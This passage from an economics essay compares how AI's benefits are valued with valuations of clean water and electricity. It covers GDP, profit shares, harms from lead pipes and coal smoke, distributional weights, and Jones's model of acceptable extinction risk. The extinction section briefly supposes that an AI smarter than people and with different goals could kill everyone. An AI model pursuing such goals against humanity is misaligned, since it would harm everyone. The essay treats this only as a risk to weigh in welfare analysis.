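But the 39-fold figure is no better as a measure of welfare. Korinek and McKelvey combine it with the training of new models in a total they call AI GDP, which was about $250 billion in 2025. At 2023 prices, that output comes to $31 trillion, more than the American economy. The $31 trillion includes purchases that nobody would have made at the old price, as does the social saving from electric light. If buyers would spend the same amount at any price, a sixteenfold price cut is worth ln 16, or about 2.8, times what they were spending. Korinek and McKelvey put revenue from AI services at $68 billion in 2024, so the price cuts of 2025 would have been worth about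 $190 billion. Even this estimate assumes that models with the same test score are equally useful at work, which the researchers call uncertain.

Issue 459 of the newsletter Import AI discussed the research as a sign that the economy is changing faster than official data show. One reader objected that GDP already includes all consumption, investment, government spending and net exports, and asked what AI adds that falls outside them. The objection is mostly right for AI services that people buy. Korinek and McKelvey, one of whom also works at Anthropic's research institute, worry that if AI replaces labor on a large scale, official statistics will register the change too late. They do not claim that mismeasurement of AI already changes the headline figures much.

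### Data centers, business purchases and free use

Spending on data centers has the opposite effect from falling prices, because it raises GDP before anyone benefits. Wells reports that investment in AI accounted for nearly 92 percent of American GDP growth in the first half of 2025. Digging trenches for water mains likewise adds to GDP before the mains supply any water. The spending on data centers counts even if they later stand idle. The 92 percent may also overstate AI's part in growth, depending on how the estimate treats imports, since GDP excludes chips made abroad. AI GDP also includes spending that comes before its benefits, as $110 billion of the $250 billion is computing power for research and for training models that people will use later.

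When a business buys AI, the purchase does not count separately in GDP because its cost is already part of the price of what the business sells. Economists at Goldman Sachs argued that this leaves billions of dollars of AI activity unmeasured (Fortune, 2025). The rule prevents double counting, but it makes AI's contribution hard to find. Suppose an insurer pays $1 million for AI, saves $3 million on claims handling and cuts its premiums by $2 million. Its customers are better off by $2 million, yet total spending on insurance falls. Real output rises only when the people who handled the claims produce something else.

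In *Making AI Count*, Coyle and Poquiz (2025) compare measuring AI to measuring the arrival of steam. Tables of what industries bought and sold would have shown more steam engines and more cotton, but not the rise of the factory. They suggest that counts of new factories and urban textile workers would have been a useful addition. For AI, the equivalent might be a regular count of the tasks firms have reorganized around it.

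Free use of AI hardly appears in the statistics. Coyle and Poquiz cite figures from 2025 in which about 15.5 million of ChatGPT's roughly 400 million weekly users paid for a standard subscription. National accounts record no household spending for the others. When a company adds AI to its word processor at no extra charge, statisticians should record a fall in the software's quality-adjusted price, but they find such improvements difficult to measure. Korinek and McKelvey's estimate does include free use, because they start from data centers' electricity consumption instead of sales.

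### From revenue to welfare

A tempting shortcut is to multiply AI companies' revenue by some fixed number. William Nordhaus, who measured the price of light, seemed to supply the number in a 2004 paper, *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*. He estimated that innovators kept about 2.2 percent of the gains from new technology in the United States between 1948 and 2001. Nearly all the rest went to consumers, mostly through lower prices. By his estimate, innovators keep about 7 percent at first, and competitors then erode that share by about a fifth each year. If they keep 2.2 percent, then

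total gain = innovators' profit / 0.022

or about 45 times the profit. The table applies this to Korinek and McKelvey's figures for the United States in 2025. They model revenue as one and a half times the cost of the computing power that serves users, so it is a rough estimate and not a sum of company accounts.

| Figure used as the innovators' profit | Amount | Total gain if they keep 2.2% | Total gain if they keep 7% |
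|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from AI services | $164 billion | $7.5 trillion | $2.3 trillion |
| Revenue minus computing and staff costs of the services | $44 billion | $2.0 trillion | $0.6 trillion |
| The same, minus computing for research and training | −$66 billion | −$3.0 trillion | −$0.9 trillion |

The top row gives a gain equal to a quarter of the American economy, about 65 times the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's estimate of $116 billion for July 2025. But it counts revenue as profit, while Nordhaus counted only profit above a normal return on investment, which none of the three rows measures exactly. The bottom row is also absurd, because it makes AI look harmful merely for being in a phase of heavy investment. Spreading the cost of training over several years would give a figure between the last two rows, and whether it was positive or negative would depend on how long a model stays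 useful.

The 2.2 percent figure is also an average over an entire economy and half a century, and individual technologies can differ greatly from it. American railroads kept about 7 percent of their return to society in 1890, so using 2.2 percent would have overstated their value threefold. A city waterworks that only covers its costs makes no profit, so the formula would give clean water a value of zero. With AI, part of the profit goes to chipmakers, whose accounts are not in the table, and part of the revenue comes from customers who used to pay other firms for the same work.

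Revenue is more useful as a minimum. If customers know what they are buying, the services they pay for are worth at least $164 billion a year to them, before subtracting what they pay. Revenue does not measure how much more the services are worth.

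## Subtracting harms and asking who gains

The estimates so far mostly leave out people a technology made worse off. Sanitation and electrification both harmed some people, including infants who died from lead in tap water or smoke from power plants. An assessor who subtracts harms from AI's gains should do the same for the older technologies. Who gained also matters, because an extra $100 is worth more to a poor family than to a rich one.

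### Lead pipes, sewage and coal smoke

Engineers liked lead for the service pipes that connected American homes to the water mains because it bent easily around obstacles and lasted about 35 years, compared with 16 for plain iron. In 1900, 23 percent of Americans lived in cities with at least some lead service pipes, according to *Lead, Mortality, and Productivity* (Clay, Troesken and Haines, 2010). Soft or acidic water dissolved the lead. When Massachusetts health officials tested household taps that year, they found an average of 315 parts per billion of lead in normal use, 21 times the limit that American regulators set in 1991.

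The acidity of a city's water depends largely on local rock and soil, which helps researchers separate the effect of lead from other differences between cities. Clay, Troesken and Haines (2014), in *Lead and Mortality*, compared American cities that differed in water acidity and type of service pipe. They estimated that in cities with only lead pipes, reducing the water's acidity from a fairly high level to that of the median city would have cut infant mortality in 1900 by 7 to 33 percent, or at least 12 deaths per 1,000 births. Troesken (2008), in *Lead Water Pipes and Infant Mortality*, found that lead pipes raised infant mortality by 25 to 50 percent in the average Massachusetts town. These estimates vary widely, but even the lowest is more than half the 11 to 12 percent reduction that the 25-city study attributed to filtration.

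Few people noticed the harm from lead pipes at the time, because infant deaths were falling for other reasons and doctors mistook lead poisoning in children for colic, polio or appendicitis. *Lead Pipes and Child Mortality* (Clay, Troesken and Haines, 2006) puts the number of children killed in the tens of thousands.

The usual valuations of clean water do not subtract infant deaths from lead pipes. Beach's *Water infrastructure and health in U.S. cities* estimates that ending waterborne disease saved 94 to 187 lives a year in a typical city of 78,000 people. It values those lives at $48 million to $97 million in 2011 dollars, compares that with the cost of construction, and mentions lead pipes only in a footnote. If such a city had 30 births a year per 1,000 people, 12 extra infant deaths per 1,000 births would mean about 28 deaths a year, offsetting 15 to 30 percent of the lives saved.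 This correction applies only to cities with both lead pipes and acidic water, which were common on the East Coast.

Cutler and Miller's return of 23 to 1 also leaves out the harm from lead, but with better reason. They measured the effect of treating water that already ran through the pipes, and people would have swallowed the lead whether or not the water was treated. An assessor should subtract the lead deaths when valuing running water as a whole.

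Sewers moved some of the danger to other towns. Upstream of Pittsburgh, 75 municipalities emptied raw sewage into the two rivers that supplied the city's water, and in the late nineteenth century Pittsburgh had the highest typhoid rate of any major American city. Beach, Ferrie and colleagues (2014), in *Typhoid Fever, Water Quality, and Human Capital Formation*, studied 18 cities downstream from another city. When typhoid killed 100 more people per 100,000 upstream, it killed about 8 more per 100,000 downstream the following year.

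An assessor can easily count harm to a downstream city as a benefit. Suppose an upstream city builds sewers that save 50 lives a year at home but cause 20 deaths a year downstream. The downstream city then builds a filter that saves those 20 people. Adding the lives saved by each project gives 70 a year, but only 50 more people survive each year than before either city built anything. A difference-in-differences study can also overstate the benefit of the sewers if its comparison group includes the downstream city, because the extra deaths there make the upstream city look better by comparison.

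Much of the harm from electricity came from burning coal. *Canary in a Coal Mine* (Clay, Lewis and Severnini, 2024) used data on all major American coal-fired power plants from 1938 to 1962 and found large harms to health, which the plants' benefits only partly offset. Lewis had found that infant mortality fell as power reached farms, so the same plant could protect infants in one county and endanger them in another. Estimates of consumer surplus, including Greenwood and Kopecky's 92 percent of consumption, leave out the harm from smoke, because a household deciding what electricity is worth to it has no reason to consider people who live downwind of the plant.

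The usual valuations omit some benefits too. Beach, Ferrie and colleagues estimate that ending typhoid would have raised the adult earnings of people born in these cities by about 1 percent. They calculate that the extra earnings alone would have covered the cost of the waterworks. In a city without lead pipes, clean water might therefore have been worth more than the usual valuations suggest.

### The matching harms from AI

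AI has its own versions of these harms, and an assessor could measure each one against what would have happened without AI.

| Harm | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Lost earnings | Follow the pay of workers whose jobs AI can do, and compare it with the pay of similar workers in other jobs |
| Fraud and security damage | Add up losses reported by victims, banks and insurers, and subtract an estimate of what criminals would have taken anyway |
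| Dependence | Take AI away from regular users for a while, and compare their work with that of people who never used it |
| Pollution from power supply | Find out which power plants run more because of data centers, and estimate the deaths their smoke causes |
| Higher prices for other goods | Compare actual prices with an estimate of prices without AI companies' purchases |

The harm from lost earnings is easy to overstate because one person's loss is often partly another's gain. Suppose a firm replaces a translator who earns $40,000 a year with software that costs $5,000 a year. She finds a new job after six months, at $30,000 a year. In the first year she loses $25,000, while the firm and its customers gain $35,000. The net gain is $10,000. Counting only her loss would make AI look harmful, while counting only the firm's savings would exaggerate the benefit. The Danish payroll records,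 which end in 2024, show no average loss of earnings.

Fraud also moves money from one person to another, but few people would count the thief's gain as a benefit. The total should include what banks and households spend to protect themselves. It should also allow for the fraud that AI prevents, since banks use AI to spot suspicious payments.

Like collective traps, dependence can make the measured benefit larger than the real one. Suppose a student would have had to be paid $20 to give up her chatbot for a month when she first used it. A year later she would have to be paid $60, because she has lost the habit of writing without it. A survey would show her monthly benefit rising by $40, although the chatbot may be no more useful to her than before.

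To measure the harm from pollution, researchers could adapt the coal study's method and compare infant deaths near power plants that ran more after a data center opened with infant deaths near plants that did not. They should use the plants that supplied the extra power, because a region's average electricity may be much cleaner than the additional electricity it generates for a data center.

### Fewer phones under $200

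AI can also make other goods more expensive, even for people who never use it. Phones and AI data centers both need memory chips, and the market research firm IDC says that AI orders and supply agreements now take about half of the available memory capacity. IDC expected the average price of a smartphone to rise about 29 percent in 2026, and sales of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027 (Android Authority, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*, 2026).

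That fall of 353 million overstates how many people will go without a phone. A phone that cost $160 in 2025 would cost $206 after a 29 percent rise, so it would leave the under-$200 group even if the same person still bought it. But some people will go without or keep an old phone longer, since IDC also expected total phone shipments to fall in both 2026 and 2027.

Suppose the price of a phone rises from $150 to $195. Someone who still buys it is $45 worse off. Someone who would have paid at most $160 goes without it and loses $10 of consumer surplus. The extra $45 mostly goes to chipmakers and their suppliers, so their gain may largely offset the buyer's loss in a worldwide total, but the buyer is still worse off.

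Many buyers of the cheapest phones probably do not use AI. The IWB Blog reports that 88 to 94 percent of people in high-income countries are online, compared with 16 to 23 percent in low-income countries. A cheap phone would give many of those still offline their first access to a chatbot.

### Weighting gains to rich and poor

Adding up dollars treats the phone buyer's $45 as equal to $45 of chipmakers' profit. Distributional weights correct for this by giving more weight to gains and losses of people who have less:

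weight = (reference consumption / person's consumption)^*γ*

Here *γ* sets how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If *γ* is 0, every dollar counts equally. If *γ* is 1, a dollar counts twice as much for someone who consumes half as much. The table shows the same $300 gain for two people, with the richer person's consumption as the reference.

| | Richer person | Poorer person |
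|---|---|---|
| Yearly consumption | $60,000 | $3,000 |
| Gain | $300 | $300 |
| Gain as a share of consumption | 0.5% | 10% |
| Weighted gain if *γ* = 1 | $300 | $6,000 |
| Weighted gain if *γ* = 2 | $300 | $120,000 |

The formula is exact only for small gains, so it somewhat overstates the last figure. With *γ* at 1, a $45 loss to someone living on $3,000 a year cancels a $900 gain to someone living on $60,000.

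A *γ* of 1 gives the same ranking as averaging everyone's percentage gains, so an assessor who has already averaged them should not apply the weights again. Dividing total dollars by total consumption, as in the 0.9 percent figure for AI in the United States, involves no weighting.

One argument for adding up plain dollars and leaving fairness to politicians is that governments can redistribute money through taxes. This has some force within a country but much less for the whole world, because no tax system takes money from chipmakers' shareholders and gives it to phone buyers in Mali.

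### Who gained from chlorine, and who gains from AI

Chlorination seems to have helped the people who were worse off. Research summarized by the NBER covers American cities from 1906 to 1938, when Black infants were much more likely to die than White infants. Chlorination reduced deaths among Black infants but not noticeably among White infants, which narrowed the ratio between the two death rates by 10 percent. Among Black children under two, deaths from diarrhea fell by 17 percent. Filtration, which cost far more, reduced Black and White infant deaths about equally.

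Black children may have gained more from chlorine because they were more often poorly nourished, and so more vulnerable to infection. Chlorine could help them because it reached every tap on the system. The historian Werner Troesken argued that Black and White families lived so close together in many cities that denying clean water to one group was costly and endangered the other.

Access to water was less equal in more segregated cities, where it was easier to leave Black households out. Beach, Parman and Saavedra, in *Segregation and the Initial Provision of Water in the United States*, found that segregated cities built waterworks earlier but took longer to connect everyone and to eliminate typhoid.

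The estimated effect of chlorine on Black infants may be inaccurate. Beach points out that a similar analysis of all infants together implied that chlorine raised infant mortality by 8 to 9 percent, which is hard to believe.

Researchers know less about who gains from AI. Among American users, the amount people would need to be paid to give it up hardly varies with income, so poorer users gain more as a share of their income. But the average amount is almost 11 times the median, so a minority of users receive most of the measured surplus. Workers in business and finance also report saving more time than workers in general. None of these figures covers people without internet access, who numbered about 2.2 billion in 2025.

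In a paper that the IWB Blog summarizes, Isabella Loaiza and Roberto Rigobon of MIT argue that AI's benefits will spread widely only with the right investments and institutions, such as training, labor standards and taxes. They compare these with the roads and traffic laws that made cars useful. Some uses of AI would need less of this support than others. A family needs a device and a connection to use a chatbot, but if AI helped to discover a vaccine that governments gave to every child, its benefits would spread much as chlorine's did.

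### How much risk of extinction faster growth would justify

Some AI researchers worry that an AI smarter than people and with different goals could kill everyone. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much of this risk people should accept in exchange for faster growth. He argues that the largest benefits and the worst dangers are likely to arrive together, because both require extremely capable AI. Anyone who credits AI with the effect of ten industrial revolutions should therefore also consider this danger.

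In Jones's simpler model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by a rate *g* but brings a probability *δ* of human extinction. Another year of use is worthwhile as long as

value of a year of life / yearly consumption ≤ *g* / *δ*

In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 by Jones's estimate, or about 6 times annual consumption per person of about $40,000. If AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year with a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, the ratio of growth to risk is 10. People should then use AI until they are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their consumption. How long that takes depends on *γ*, which has the same meaning as in distributional weights.

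| *γ* | Years of using AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

With *γ* at 1, people should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times as rich. With *γ* at 2, they should stop using AI after less than five years, because extra consumption soon adds little to their welfare while extinction would still take all of that welfare away. If the yearly risk were 2 percent, the right side would be 5, and they should not use AI at all. Jones says he made up both risks to illustrate the model.

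Poorer people have more reason to take the gamble. With *γ* at 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at 2.5 times their own consumption. At a yearly risk of 2 percent, this person would want to use AI, but the average American would not. People who agree about the danger may therefore still disagree about AI because their incomes differ.

### Why longer lives change the answer

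Jones's second model has a single risk of extinction at the moment people adopt AI. It also allows AI to lengthen lives. With *γ* at 2 and today's consumption set to 1, a year of life has a score of

yearly welfare = 7 − 1/*c*

The score is 6 today and 6.5 if consumption doubles, and it can't exceed 7 even if consumption becomes infinite. Adding up all future years gives

total welfare = 7 / (*d* + *m*) − 1 / (*d* + *m* + *g*)

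where *m* is the yearly death rate, *g* is the growth of consumption, and *d* is the rate at which later years count for less, after allowing for births. Jones sets *d* at 1 percent. Without AI, he assumes growth of 2 percent and a death rate of 1 percent, so total welfare is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04, or 325. The highest acceptable risk is the one at which the gamble is worth no more than going without AI:

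highest acceptable risk = 1 − (325 / total welfare with AI)

| What AI does if people survive | Total welfare | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Raises growth to 10% | 341.7 | 4.9% |
| Makes consumption infinite at once | 350 | 7.1% |
| Raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate | 458 | 29% |

Halving the death rate raises welfare far more than infinite consumption would, because extra consumption can add at most 1 point to a year's score, while each extra year of life adds 6 points or more. Longer lives also directly offset the risk of extinction, since both change life expectancy.

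Halving the death rate in Jones's model doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, more than even Amodei's forecast of 150. Curing both cancer and heart disease would add about six years. With six more years of life and growth of 10 percent, Jones's formula gives a highest acceptable risk of about 7.6 percent. The case for taking a large risk therefore depends on slowing aging, for which Amodei's argument is weakest.

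Giving more weight to the distant future can raise or lower the highest acceptable extinction risk. Suppose AI makes consumption infinite and *d* falls from 1 to −0.45 percent. If AI does not lengthen lives, the highest acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI also halves the death rate, it rises from 30 to 91 percent. Much of that rise comes from treating a larger population at any one time as a gain in itself. Someone who cares about how well people live, and not how many there are, need not count that gain.

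### When a small risk outweighs everything else

Even a tiny risk of extinction could cancel the benefits that surveys have measured. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's estimate of $183 billion a year comes to about $540 per American. If a statistical life is valued at $10 million, a 1 in 19,000 yearly risk of death costs each person about the same amount. If AI added more than that to everyone's risk of dying, the harm would exceed the measured benefit. This calculation counts only people alive today, and including future generations would make the acceptable risk smaller.

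Nobody can measure a risk of 1 in 19,000 for an event that has never happened. Leaving extinction risk out amounts to guessing that it is zero, but critics could fairly say that including it replaces a careful estimate with a guess that determines the whole result. An assessor can avoid choosing a number by reporting the gain without extinction risk, along with the level of risk that would cancel that gain. Readers can then judge for themselves whether the true risk is far above or below that level.

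An account of the deaths AI has prevented and the hours it has saved up to 2026 can leave out extinction, because it has not happened. But a forecast of what AI will do for humanity must include the risk of extinction, since people will receive the forecast benefits only if they survive.

Jones notes two ways his calculation may mislead. Spending on safety could lower the risk, so waiting may be better than adopting AI now or rejecting it. His model also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of people. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, so they would accept less risk than his figures suggest.

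Another objection is that the comparison should treat all three technologies alike. Electricity helped make nuclear weapons possible, because enriching uranium for the first bombs took enormous amounts of power. An assessor who subtracts the danger of catastrophe from AI's gains should also subtract part of the danger of nuclear war from electricity's. AI may also reduce some dangers, for example by helping researchers develop vaccines during a pandemic, and the assessor should count that as a gain.
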